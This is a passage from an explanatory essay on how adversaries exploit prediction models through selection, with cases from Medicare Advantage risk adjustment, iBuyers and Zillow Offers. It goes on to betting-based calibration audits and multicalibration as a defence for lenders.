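In early 2026, CMS officials published their own analysis of coding. They applied V28 to data from 2022 and found that coding would have raised scores by only 1.5 to 2 percentage points after the standard reduction, according to the summary by Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) contrasted this with an earlier MedPAC estimate of 10% and argued that the commission greatly exaggerates the problem.

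The two figures describe different formulas. *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (Lieberman and Ginsburg, Health Affairs Forefront, 2026) points out that the 10% figure, on which CMS and MedPAC agreed, was for 2022 under the old version. MedPAC's estimate for 2026, under V28, is 4%. This is higher than the CMS figure partly because it allows for further growth in coding after 2022. Adler and colleagues think the CMS analysis probably overstates how much V28 will achieve, because it assumes that insurers do not respond to the change.

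None of this affects the $57 billion for selection, but the industry has a better argument against that figure. MedPAC can observe selection directly only for people who spent time in traditional Medicare before joining a private plan. FTI Consulting, in a critique that insurers' trade associations supported, objects that people who joined private plans directly may have quite different costs. MedPAC includes these people in its total, but has to infer selection among them from the people it can observe and from outside studies.

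Researchers at Humana, a large Medicare Advantage insurer, estimated that selection raised payments by 4.9% to 5.8% between 2020 and 2022 (Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*). They used records of the services that 1.4 million private-plan members received and priced those services at traditional Medicare's rates. When they tried to reproduce MedPAC's method, they got 8.2% to 8.8%, still below the 10% to 15% that MedPAC had published, so some of the disagreement comes from differences they could not resolve.

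Their lower figure also depends on adjustments for plan type and geography. Without them, it would be 2.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher, about the same as their reproduction of MedPAC's estimate. The records reflect both who joins private plans and how those plans manage care, and the study cannot fully separate the two.

On the other side, MedPAC cites two studies that found even more selection among people who joined private plans directly than among those who switched. It also checks its estimates against insurers' bids. Without selection or intensive coding, the bids would imply that private plans spend 28% less on medical care than traditional Medicare would. Recent studies put the true saving at 12% to 16%, which suggests that selection and coding account for much of the apparent saving. Lieberman and Ginsburg also find MedPAC's method credible, but they are not neutral, since they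 co-wrote an earlier study that found substantial selection and Ginsburg is a former vice chair of the commission.

There is therefore good evidence that selection raises payments, but the size of the increase is disputed. MedPAC estimates that these members would cost $540 billion in traditional Medicare in 2026. Even at Humana's rates, selection would add roughly $26 billion to $31 billion to that amount.

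### Selling a home to an algorithm

Companies known as iBuyers, such as Opendoor and Offerpad, estimate a home's value by algorithm, make a cash offer within hours and resell the homes they buy, usually within six months. An owner who accepts gets a lower price but avoids a sale process that takes about 90 days on average. Accepting also reveals that the owner considers the offer good enough, given what they know about the home.

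An owner knows about problems, such as a damp basement or noisy neighbours, that an algorithm working from floor area and location misses. If these problems make the home worth less than the algorithm's estimate, the offer is attractive. If the algorithm misses a fine view, the owner will do better to list the home. Even owners with no special knowledge tend to sell to the company that overestimated the most if they collect offers from several companies and take the highest.

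Suppose an algorithm values each of 100 similar homes at $300,000. Half are worth $280,000 and half $320,000, so the estimates are correct on average. The company offers $295,000 for each, expecting to earn $5,000 per home before costs. Most owners would give up no more than $10,000 of their home's value for a quick sale. All 50 owners of the cheaper homes accept, since they would have taken $270,000. Owners of the better homes want at least $310,000 and refuse unless they urgently need to move, so the company's result depends on how many of them urgently need to move.

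| Owners of better homes who accept | Homes bought | Average value | Profit per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 50 | $280,000 | −$15,000 |
| 10 of 50 | 60 | $286,667 | −$8,333 |
| 30 of 50 | 80 | $295,000 | 0 |
| 50 of 50 | 100 | $300,000 | $5,000 |

The company needs 60% of the owners of better homes to be in a hurry to sell in order to break even. These hurried owners play the same role as the dealer's customers who trade because they need cash. Lowering the offer to $275,000 would restore a $5,000 profit on each of the cheaper homes, but even fewer owners of better homes would then sell.

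Smaller errors can eliminate the problem. If the homes were worth $295,000 and $305,000, every owner would accept $295,000, because none would lose more than the $10,000 that a quick sale is worth to them. The company would earn the $5,000 it expected. An estimate is safe from selection as long as its errors are small compared with what the other side gains from the deal.

### How iBuyers limit their losses

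*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found that real iBuyers behave as though they face this problem. They pay about 3.6% less than other buyers for comparable homes, or roughly $9,000 less on an average home, and earn a gross return of about 5%. Their share of sales in Phoenix, Arizona, grew from under 1% in 2015 to about 6% in 2018, which was still a small part of the market.

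iBuyers avoid homes that are hard to value. A home's recorded characteristics, area and sale date explain over 80% of the variation in iBuyers' prices, compared with 68% for other sales. In the areas where they operate, iBuyers buy none of the quarter of homes that are hardest to price this way, and they earn their lowest returns on the hard-to-price homes they do buy. This is consistent with owners selecting against them, although the study has no data on what individual owners knew.

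iBuyers also avoid homes that are likely to sell slowly, because an empty home needs maintenance and earns no rent. These holding costs make selection worse, since the company has to lower its offers to cover them and owners of good homes are then less willing to sell.

To separate these effects, Buchak and colleagues built a model of the housing market and fitted it to the data. In the model, if iBuyers could judge a home's quality only from its basic recorded features, their market share would fall from about 5% to just above 1%. A slow buyer with perfect information would have a share near zero, because owners sell to iBuyers mainly for speed. Better valuation therefore helps iBuyers only if it doesn't slow them down. Even with perfect technology, their share in the model would be at most about 20% of sales.

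### Why Zillow Offers lost money

Zillow, a US property website, closed its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, in November 2021, after writing down the value of its homes by about $304 million in one quarter. People often cite this loss as an example of selection against an algorithm, but it has several other possible causes.

Zillow itself blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices several months ahead. The company needed to predict what a home would sell for after renovation, and the market cooled in the second half of 2021 after rapid growth. If an algorithm overestimates every home by 5%, the company loses money even if owners accept or refuse its offers at random. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Zillow had also raised its offers to buy more homes, which would be a business decision and not an error by the algorithm. A shortage of workers also delayed renovations, so Zillow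 held homes for longer.

These causes can also reinforce each other. When offers are too high for all homes, more owners accept, and those whose homes have hidden problems have the most to gain.

Homes whose owners rejected Zillow's offers would help show whether the problem was forecasting or selection. If it was forecasting, those homes should later have sold below Zillow's estimates by about as much as the homes it bought, whereas if it was selection, they should have done better relative to their estimates. A company can make this comparison while it is still operating if it keeps its rejected offers and matches them with later sale prices. Without such data, it is hard to infer from the size of Zillow's losses how much selection contributed.

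### Improving a prediction that others select against

In both markets, how accurate a prediction needs to be depends on what the other side knows. Medicare's 2004 formula explained 11% of the variation in costs, up from 1%, but research that Brown and colleagues cite suggests insurers could predict at least 20% to 25%. That gap was enough for selection to continue, and more money depended on it under the new formula. Homeowners know more about their homes than any iBuyer's algorithm does, so iBuyers buy only where that knowledge is worth little.

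Medicare cannot copy this strategy. An iBuyer can lower its offer for a doubtful home or make none, but CMS must pay the formula's amount for anyone who joins a private plan. A decision-maker who cannot refuse cases needs better predictions for the groups an adversary can identify, and should test a new model on those groups before using it. Brown and colleagues suggest looking for diseases whose costs vary with a trait insurers can easily observe, such as sex or ethnicity, and adding those combinations of disease and trait to the formula. This is a simple form of group correction, which multicalibration does systematically.

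Routine updates to the formula can increase overpayment. CMS refits it to the people in traditional Medicare, but the cheapest patients with each disease are the most likely to have left for private plans. In the three-type example, once all the patients in remission have left, the remaining cancer patients cost 13 on average. A refitted formula would pay 13 for every cancer patient, doubling the overpayment for a patient in remission from 3.5 to 7.

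Brown and colleagues propose using patients' movement between plans as evidence instead. If people with a particular disease start leaving traditional Medicare for private plans, the formula probably overpays for them, and CMS could reduce the payment. A lender or home buyer can do the same by watching for groups that begin to apply or accept offers unusually often, before the losses appear.

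## Measuring exposure by betting against the model

A change in who applies can be a sign that a lender's model has a blind spot, but it doesn't show how much the blind spot could cost. The lender can find out before an adversary does by having an auditor bet imaginary money against the model's forecasts on past cases.

### The betting game

For each case, the model states a probability p and the auditor chooses a stake s. A positive stake is a bet that the event will happen, and a negative stake is a bet that it won't. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the auditor's capital changes by

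s × (y − p).

An auditor who stakes 1 on a default with a stated probability of 20% wins 0.8 if the applicant defaults and loses 0.2 if the applicant repays. If 20% of such applicants default, the wins and losses cancel out on average, whatever the stake, so the auditor can expect a profit only by finding cases where the stated probability is wrong. If the auditor's capital keeps growing, they have probably found such cases, and an adversary could exploit them too.

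*Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* (Vovk, 2018) builds a theory of forecasting on this game. Forecaster states the probabilities, Skeptic bets against them, and Reality decides the outcomes in any way. Vovk proves that Forecaster can stop Skeptic's capital from ever growing if Skeptic has to reveal beforehand how much they will stake at each possible forecast, and this amount varies continuously with the forecast. If Skeptic would bet on the event at forecasts of both 0% and 100%, Forecaster states 100%, which leaves Skeptic nothing to win. If Skeptic would bet against the event at both, Forecaster states 0%. Otherwise, the stake is zero at some forecast, and Forecaster states that one.

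A forecaster can do well on a known test without knowing anything about the events, so a good result is weak evidence of good forecasts. For example, a forecaster could state 50% in the first round and then forecast 100% whenever the event happened in the previous round and 0% whenever it didn't. An auditor who always stakes 1 on the event can never be more than half a unit ahead. But if the outcomes alternate, every forecast after the first is completely wrong, and an auditor who bets against each of them wins 1 every round.

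### Betting against the lender's model

In the earlier example, a model assigns a 20% default risk to each of 1,000 applicants, but half default at a rate of 5% and half at 35%. The table shows what an auditor would win on average by staking 1 on default. The standard deviation is the typical size of a chance gain or loss if every applicant's true risk were 20%.

| Applicants the auditor bets on | Defaults | Gain | Standard deviation | Gain in standard deviations |
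|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 12.6 | 0 |
| The riskier 500 | 175 | 75 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| 40 of the riskier 500 | 14 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Chance could plausibly explain the gain of 6, but not the gain of 75. If the model were calibrated, an auditor would have about a 1 in 50 chance of winning at least 6 on a given group of 40, and one who tried 100 separate groups of this size would have an 86% chance of doing so at least once.

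The auditor converts the gain of 75 into the lender's money by multiplying it by the lender's stake of 4 per approved loan. The result, 300, equals the lender's exposure to a broker who can tell the two halves apart.

### Carrying out the audit

The auditor first sets aside cases, preferably recent ones, that the developers did not use to train the model. The auditor then uses one part of these cases to find profitable bets and the rest to test them.

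The auditor also needs the same information as the likely adversary. An auditor who sees only the scores of the 1,000 applicants will find nothing wrong. To imitate a broker who knows about last week's loans, the lender may have to buy newer credit records for a sample of past applicants. Too much information is also a problem, because an auditor who knew every outcome would report an exposure of 640 that no realistic model could remove. No audit can verify the probability assigned to a single applicant, because that applicant either defaults or doesn't.

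The auditor then looks for bets that win on the first part of the data. If there are a few dozen plausible groups, the auditor can try them all. If there are many more, the auditor can train a second model to predict y − p, the first model's error, and bet in the direction it predicts.

The auditor then weights the results by the real stakes, which are larger for larger loans and zero for applicants the lender refuses. The auditor should report the loss per loan as well as the total, because an adversary may bring in far more cases of a given kind than the past data contain, as the first broker did with recent borrowers.

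Finally, the auditor repeats the winning bets unchanged on the second part of the data. Bets that won by luck should gain about zero this time, while bets on the riskier applicants should again gain about 0.15 per case.

A lender can also run the game on new loans as their outcomes arrive. Suppose the auditor starts with 1 unit of capital and never stakes so much that the capital could fall below zero. If the forecasts are right, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5% (Ville's inequality). An auditor who suspects that loans with a 20% forecast actually default 35% of the time can choose stakes that multiply the capital by 1.75 after each default and by 0.8125 after each repayment. If the suspicion is correct, the capital will typically reach 20 after about 50 loans.

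### Why the expected calibration error can mislead

In this game, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average amount per case that an auditor would win by staking 1 every time, if they saw only the forecasts but knew the direction of the calibration error at each forecast value. An adversary who has information beyond the forecasts can win more. The model for the 1,000 applicants, for example, has an ECE of zero and an exposure of 300.

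The ECE also counts errors that never change a decision, so Hu and Wu propose the Calibration Decision Loss (CDL). For a single decision problem, they compare the average payoff from trusting the stated forecasts with the average after replacing each forecast with the observed frequency. The CDL is the largest gain from this replacement across all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. It therefore suits someone who publishes forecasts without knowing who will use them.

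In the rain example, forecasting 40% when the true frequency is 20% does no harm to someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is at least 50%. But someone who takes one when the forecast is at least 40% carries it needlessly on half of all days, so the CDL is not zero.

Hu and Wu show that the CDL is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE. A typical user can lose much less than this upper limit. Suppose a forecaster uses 100 evenly spaced probabilities 100 times each, and every one is wrong by 10 percentage points. The ECE is 0.1, so the upper limit is 0.2 per decision. A user who earns 1 for each correct yes-or-no guess guesses yes when the forecast is above 50%, so only errors in the 20 or so probabilities nearest 50% can change their guesses. They lose at most 0.02 per decision.

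The CDL still does not measure exposure. It is zero for the 1,000 applicants because it is calculated as if they all apply. It also excludes shortfalls on correct decisions, such as approving loans with a stated risk of 10% when 20% default. A lender that knows its own payoffs should measure its losses directly.

Both measures are also hard to estimate. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, explain that in general no finite number of cases is enough. If a model gives every case a slightly different probability, each forecast has only one outcome, so there is nothing to average. An auditor can estimate the CDL by considering only a limited family of corrections, such as those that never reverse the order of two forecasts. Requiring the correction to be smooth is not enough, because a smooth curve can still cross a decision threshold any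 number of times.

### Measuring calibration in many groups

Several measures summarize multicalibration in a single figure. The one proposed in *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) resembles a simple betting audit. Within each group, the auditor finds the range of forecasts where someone staking 1 in the same direction on every case would have won the most, and divides the winnings by the size of the group. The result is the Kuiper statistic, which, unlike the ECE, does not depend on where the auditor draws the bands. The auditor then scales each group's result by the chance variation expected in a group of that size, and reports the worst group's result.

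The groups can come from a random search. The program picks a characteristic, splits the cases at its median and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the group is too small, and saves every group along the way.

In one test, Guy and colleagues predicted which of 134,094 Californian households owned a tablet computer. After a standard recalibration, the statistic for all the test households was 0.0037, slightly below the 0.0045 that a perfectly calibrated model would average by chance, so a check on the whole population would have found no problem. But the worst group was still about six standard deviations away from calibration, too far to be explained by luck even in a search over 1,000 groups.

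The scaling is essential because the unscaled figures came mostly from chance variation in tiny groups. The unscaled figure for the worst group rose from 0.41 before recalibration to 0.53 afterwards, which would suggest that recalibration had made the model worse. Dai and colleagues found a similar problem in simulated credit data, where even the true default probabilities had a positive estimated multicalibration error at every sample size they tried. To see how much of a result is due to chance, an auditor can simulate outcomes from the model's own probabilities and repeat the whole search on them.

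Scaling gives less weight to small groups. This is a drawback when an adversary can select cases, because they may later send many from a group that is now small. The scaled figure is useful for deciding whether an error is real, and the stakes then determine how much the error matters.

*Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (Derhake, Devic and colleagues, 2026) studies how far a model's forecasts would have to move to become perfectly multicalibrated. This distance would help someone plan a repair, but it doesn't estimate an adversary's winnings.

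### The cost of searching many groups

Precision across many groups takes a lot of data. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), halving the error of a newly trained model takes about four times as many cases for average calibration, but about eight times as many for multicalibration. The eightfold increase applies when the number of groups grows as the target error shrinks. For a short, fixed list of groups, a fourfold increase is still enough, which is a good reason to list the likely adversaries' groups first.

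Checking an existing model can also take a lot of computation. In ordinary multicalibration, the auditor must choose one group and use it at every forecast value, although the direction of the bet can differ from value to value. Each additional value doubles the number of combinations of directions. Trying them all takes 1,024 searches for the best group with 10 possible forecasts, and about 10^15 with 50. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, Okoroafor (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can closely approximate the answer in every case.

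In the other version, swap multicalibration, the auditor can choose a different group at each forecast value. The auditor runs two separate searches per value, so 50 values need only 100 searches. Because the group can vary, the auditor needs more data, roughly in proportion to the number of forecast values. This version is more realistic for a lender, because a broker can send one kind of applicant with scores of 10% and another kind with scores of 20%. It is also more cautious, because the swap error is never smaller than the ordinary one.

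Okoroafor also finds that training a multicalibrated model is sometimes computationally easier than measuring the error of an existing one. A decision-maker who can change the model may therefore do better to correct it than to measure its error precisely.

### When the lender sees only the loans it approved

A lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused. It can still audit its current losses, because refusals have a stake of zero, but a new model is hard to audit. Suppose the lender refused some applicants because the old model put their risk above 25%, and the new model puts it at 15%. The lender would now approve these people without any record of how they repay. The new model is also especially likely to understate their risk, because its worst underestimates will tend to fall in this group.

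Test loans can provide the missing data if the lender chooses the applicants at random. If it approves one in 50 of those it would otherwise refuse, each test loan counts 50 times in the audit. With 5,000 such applicants, the lender would make 100 test loans. At a default rate of 35%, these would cost it about 40 units in total and would usually measure the rate to within 10 percentage points.

### When outcomes are late or missing

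A borrower may default years after taking out a loan, so the lender may have to estimate the default rate from an early sign of trouble. Suppose 60% of eventual defaulters miss a payment in the first three months, compared with 5% of other borrowers. If 21.5% of a group misses an early payment, its eventual default rate should be about 30%, because 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5% = 21.5%.

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) develops ways to estimate multicalibration from imperfect labels. In simulations where the relationship between the labels and the true outcomes was known, quadrupling the number of cases roughly halved the estimation error. A lender has to check that this relationship holds within each group, because borrowers who never intended to repay might make the first few payments to avoid attention.

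An auditor without outcome data can still check whether two models contradict each other. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example about investments that may double in value. The first model assigns a 10% chance of doubling to half of the investments and 70% to the other half, an average of 40%. The second model assigns 50% to all of them. They cannot both be calibrated, because the overall frequency of doubling cannot be both 40% and 50%.

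An arbitrageur, someone who profits from inconsistent prices, can bet on doubling at the first model's odds and against it at the second model's odds.

| First model's forecast | Bet at the first model's odds | Bet at the second model's odds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.9 if it doubles, −0.1 if not | −0.5 if it doubles, +0.5 if not | +0.4 either way |
| 70% | +0.3 if it doubles, −0.7 if not | −0.5 if it doubles, +0.5 if not | −0.2 either way |

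The outcome cancels because the two bets are in opposite directions, leaving only the difference between the forecasts. The two rows are equally common, so the arbitrageur earns an average of 0.1 per investment whatever happens. (In the paper, the arbitrageur gives up a tiny part of this so that both sides expect to gain.)

Kong and colleagues call two models mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make both of them calibrated. Using earlier results from economics, they show that an arbitrage opportunity exists exactly when the models are not mutually calibrated. If no single bet can win or lose more than 1, the largest guaranteed average profit is between one and two times the smallest combined calibration error that the two models could have. In the example, the two models' average errors must add up to at least 10 percentage points.

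The auditor cannot tell from the contradiction alone which model is wrong. If the auditor has good reason to think the second model is calibrated, the smallest correction to the first is to raise 10% to 20% and 70% to 80%. This lowers its mean squared error by 0.01, whatever the true frequencies in the two halves are.

Kong and colleagues tested this kind of correction on three families of language models. They used each model's original version, which was usually less accurate but better calibrated, to correct the version trained further to follow instructions. On one set of exam questions, the correction lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.127 to 0.035, but it lowered the ECE of LLaMA-3.1-8B only from 0.253 to 0.134, probably because that model's original version provided less useful information. The correction does not require known outcomes, but a small sample of them can help confirm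 which model is better calibrated.

An adversary can also exploit a model that is mutually calibrated with another. If a second model correctly gave half of the 1,000 loan applicants a 5% risk and the others 35%, its average would be 20%, the same as the lender's model. There would be no arbitrage between the two, but a broker with access to the second model could still send the lender the riskier half.

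## Calibrating on groups to stop adversaries who select cases

A broker who sends a lender only the riskier half of its applicants profits from forecasts that are right on average across both halves but wrong for each. The lender can remove that profit by making the forecasts right on average within each half. But it rarely knows which group the next broker will pick, so it needs forecasts that are right on average in many groups at once, including overlapping ones.

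### From one average to many groups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, worked out how to do this for a different purpose, to stop algorithms from treating people unfairly. In their example, a lender's algorithm does little analysis of a disadvantaged community and gives everyone in it the same low estimated chance of repaying. The estimate may be correct on average, but the community's creditworthy members cannot get loans.

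Requiring forecasts to be correct on average for a group is a weak condition. If every member of a group has a 50% chance of default, a model that gives half of them 0% and the other half 100% is correct on average. Calibration within the group rules this out because it requires forecasts to match the observed default rate at each stated probability. But a forecast of 50% for everyone is still calibrated if half of the group will certainly default and the other half will certainly repay.

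Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a large, specified collection. For every group S in the collection and every stated probability v,

P(the event happens | the case is in S and the stated probability is v) ≈ v.

If the collection includes the half that will certainly default, the model has to give that half a probability close to 100%.

The collection cannot include every possible group, because anyone who knows the outcomes could select the applicants who defaulted and claim that the model understated their risk, when they may just have been unlucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore include only groups that a fairly simple rule can identify from the data available at the time of the forecast. The rule might combine up to four characteristics, such as "under 30, renting, self-employed and new to the bank", or be a small decision tree.

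### How the correction works

The algorithm can start from an existing model's forecasts. It looks for a group and a narrow range of scores where the average forecast differs from the observed frequency by more than a chosen tolerance. It shifts the forecasts for those cases by the gap and repeats the search until it finds no gap above the tolerance.

In the earlier example, a model gives 1,000 applicants a 20% risk of default, but half of them default at a rate of 5% and half at 35%. The riskier half defaults 15 percentage points more often than forecast, so the algorithm raises their forecasts to 35%. The applicants still at 20% default only 5% of the time, so it lowers their forecasts to 5%. The lender's threshold is 25%, so it now lends only to the safer half.

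| Who applies | Lender's profit before correction | Lender's profit after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 200 | 400 |
| Only the safer 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Only the riskier 500 | −200 | 0 |

The broker who can tell the halves apart no longer gains from it. Even when nobody is selecting against it, the lender earns twice as much as before, because it no longer lends to 500 people at an average loss of 0.4 each.

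### Why the corrections come to an end

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the mean squared error to prove that the algorithm eventually stops, even though correcting the predictions for one group can miscalibrate them for another group that overlaps it.

Suppose a share m of all cases has an average gap g between the true probability p and the forecast x. Before the shift, the squared error of one of these cases is (p − x)². Afterwards it is (p − x − g)², which is lower by

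2g(p − x) − g².

The average of p − x over these cases is g, so the average reduction is 2g² − g² = g². Over the whole population, the mean squared error falls by m × g². In the lender's example, each of the two corrections lowers it by 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125.

The error cannot fall below zero, which limits the number of corrections. If the algorithm only corrects gaps of at least 5 percentage points in sets that contain at least 1% of cases, each correction reduces the error by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. The lender's original forecasts had a mean squared distance from the true probabilities of 0.0225, so the algorithm could make at most 900 corrections. If it started by forecasting 50% for everyone, the limit would be 10,000.

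A second example shows how it handles overlapping groups. A model again gives each of 1,000 applicants a 20% risk of default. Of these applicants, 250 recently borrowed and moved house, 250 only borrowed, 250 only moved and 250 did neither. The true default rates are 35% for those who did both, 25% for those who only borrowed, 15% for those who only moved and 5% for those who did neither. The collection contains the recent borrowers, the recent movers and the whole population.

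| Group and current forecast | Actual rate | Share of all cases | Gap | Fall in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers at 20% | 30% | 0.50 | +10 points | 0.005 |
| Everyone still at 20% | 10% | 0.50 | −10 points | 0.005 |
| Movers at 30% | 35% | 0.25 | +5 points | 0.000625 |
| Borrowers still at 30% | 25% | 0.25 | −5 points | 0.000625 |
| Movers at 10% | 15% | 0.25 | +5 points | 0.000625 |
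| Everyone still at 10% | 5% | 0.25 | −5 points | 0.000625 |

After the first correction, the borrowers at 30% are calibrated. Raising the forecasts of those who had also moved makes 30% too high for the rest, so the algorithm has to return to them. In this small example, it ends with the true rate for every combination. With real data, it usually stops well short of that, once there are no large gaps left in the listed groups.

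### What the correction costs in accuracy

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that multicalibration sacrifices almost no accuracy, because every correction lowers the mean squared error. But in *MCGrad* (2025), Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, most of them at Meta, write that multicalibration has had little uptake in industry for three reasons: existing methods need someone to list the groups by hand, they do not scale well, and they can make a model worse by other measures of performance.

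Both positions can be right, because the proof assumes that the algorithm estimates the gaps accurately enough. If it estimates a gap with an error of e, the mean squared error falls by m × (g² − e²). A correction therefore helps when the error is smaller than the true gap, and does harm when the estimated gap is mostly noise.

Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, found signs of this in simulations. The corrected models had lower squared error than the original models, but higher squared error than models trained with the same kind of stepwise correction to minimize squared error alone. Adding more groups and score bands improved calibration but slightly raised squared error, particularly when it split the data into many small sets. The remedy was to stop the corrections early, and cross-validation (testing each stopping point on data held back from the fit) was reliable for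 choosing when.

### The limit on an adversary's profit

The adversary decides which cases to send, and the lender's threshold decides which of those become loans. Call the resulting set of loans A. In a population of N cases, the total expected shortfall relative to the forecasts is

stake × N × (share of cases in A) × (actual default rate in A − average stated rate in A).

The calibration error on A is the product of the last two factors. If A belongs to the collection that the model covers, and the error on every covered set is at most α, then

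total expected shortfall ≤ stake × α × N.

The bound holds for any covered set the adversary picks, even if the lender doesn't know the choice in advance. But A has to be covered as a whole. If the lender has only checked each score band separately, the errors in the bands below the threshold can add up. With five of these bands, each with an error of up to α, the bound is five times as high.

With 100,000 applicants, a stake of 4 and an α of 0.002, an adversary can cause an expected shortfall of at most 800 units. This is small across the whole portfolio, but if the adversary concentrates on a few loans, the shortfall on each of them can be large.

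| Share of the population in A | Loans | Largest possible gap | Largest shortfall per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.4 points | 0.016 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4 points | 0.16 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 20 points | 0.80 |

Ye and Li derive the same relationship for changes of population, where the error is guaranteed to be at most α divided by the new population's share of the original. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) describes tolerance of errors on rare sets as a practical advantage of this kind of definition. That tolerance is an advantage when cases arrive at random, but if a broker brings in 20,000 applicants of the kind in the last row, the shortfall could reach 16,000 units.

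A lender with this worry needs a limit on the gap itself. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define the error this way, relative to the size of each set, and allow exceptions only for a small fraction of each group. Suppose the gap is at most 2 percentage points in every set that holds at least 1% of applicants, with no limit for smaller sets. The shortfall on any set the limit covers is then at most 0.08 per loan, however many of these applicants the broker finds.

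The lender should also use bands of loan size to define its groups, because the same gap costs more on a larger loan.

### Why correct group averages are not enough

Multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average forecast for each group be correct, is easier to achieve. It protects a decision-maker who accepts every case, but not one who applies a threshold.

Suppose a model forecasts a 10% default risk for 100 recent borrowers and a 40% risk for another 100, but their actual default rates are 30% and 20% respectively. The average forecast and the actual default rate across all 200 are both 25%, so checking only the group's average doesn't reveal the errors. The lender approves only the borrowers with a 10% forecast, expecting to earn 0.6 per loan on average, but it loses 0.2 per loan instead. It also refuses the other 100, who would have earned it 0.2 each on average.

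The broker does not need to know which borrowers' risk the model underestimates. They can send all 200, and the lender will approve the bad loans by applying its own threshold.

### When the population changes

An adversary's selection is a special case of a common problem in statistics, where someone has data on one population and needs to know about another. The usual solution is to reweight the data. A researcher who has surveyed too many old people, for example, gives each of them less weight. The researcher has to know the new population's makeup and repeat the calculation for every new population.

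Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, show that a single model can do almost as well as reweighting for many populations at once. Their collection consists of weights, which need not be 0 or 1. For example, a broker who sends only the riskier half of the applicants gives them a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 0. If the model's average error is close to zero under every set of weights in the collection, its average forecast is close to the truth in every population that those weights produce. They prove that the error is at most slightly larger than that of reweighting, even though the model has never seen the new population.

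They tested this on 15-year death rates in two US health surveys. They trained the model on 20,050 adults in the first survey, of whom 27.7% had died, and used it to predict the rate in the second, which was 17.6%. The corrected model was a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that they adjusted by repeatedly fitting linear regressions to its errors. The table shows the size of the error in percentage points for some groups.

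| Group in the second survey | Actual death rate | Error if using the first survey's rate | Uncorrected model | Corrected model | Reweighting for this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | 10.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Women | 16.5% | 8.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Aged 18–24 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Aged 65–69 | 45.5% | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Aged 75 and over | 86.3% | 4.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
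| Hispanic | 10.2% | 8.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The correction reduced the error in 11 of the 12 reported groups, and the average error fell from 2.1 to 1.1 percentage points. It was also more accurate than reweighting in seven of the 12, even though reweighting used data from the second survey and a separate calculation for each group. But for people aged 18 to 24, the remaining error was almost as large as the death rate. A lender can expect similarly large errors, relative to the default rate, for small groups that rarely default.

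This experiment tests only group averages, because Kim and colleagues use multiaccuracy in their main result. The experiment is good evidence that the method can predict total defaults in a changed population, but weaker evidence that it protects a lender who approves only part of that population.

### Choosing which selection rules to cover

The guarantee weakens as the adversary's rule moves away from those in the collection. Ye and Li's version of the theorem accounts for this with a term for the distance between the actual change of population and the nearest one that the correction covers.

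Kim and colleagues saw the effect in a second experiment, on whether people had voted in the 2014 US midterm election. They measured how 31,319 volunteers for online surveys differed from 20,000 respondents in high-quality surveys, then exaggerated the difference to create increasingly extreme populations. When they used a smooth formula to create these populations, a model corrected with linear regressions remained accurate, but one corrected with decision trees had considerable errors. The tree-corrected model did well when they used a decision tree instead of the formula.

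Ye and Li found almost the reverse in their simulations. Trees achieved much more on irregularly shaped groups than linear corrections, which achieved little, so Ye and Li suggest trees are safer for someone who knows little about the likely changes. Neither experiment included an adversary, who would look for whichever kind of rule the lender had left out. Someone protecting a system should therefore correct it with more than one kind of rule, starting with groups that are easy to act on, such as the combinations of disease and sex in Medicare.

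### How much data the correction needs

In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' guarantee, the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 1,000 groups to a million about doubles it. But halving the size of the smallest group requires about 2.8 times as many cases.

To measure a default rate of about 20% to within 2 percentage points, a lender needs roughly 1,600 outcomes. If the smallest set it wants to protect contains one in every 1,000 applicants, the lender needs about 1.6 million past loans to get that many outcomes from the set.

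Reusing the same data for every correction also makes the algorithm gradually fit chance patterns in that data, because each correction affects which sets it checks next. Collecting fresh data for every round would prevent this but require far more records. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead have the algorithm submit a guess for each set. If the guess is close enough, the algorithm receives only a confirmation. Otherwise, it receives the observed rate with random noise added. These responses contain too little information about individual records for the algorithm to overfit to them.

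The number of cases needed in theory has since fallen sharply. According to *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025), previous efficient methods needed about 1,000 times as many cases to halve the error. Okoroafor has now shown that an efficient method needs only the eightfold increase described earlier, the best possible rate, provided it has a routine for finding the worst group.

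### Selecting on the outcome

The results on population change do not cover adversaries who know the outcome itself, because those results assume that people with the same recorded characteristics default at the same rate before and after the change.

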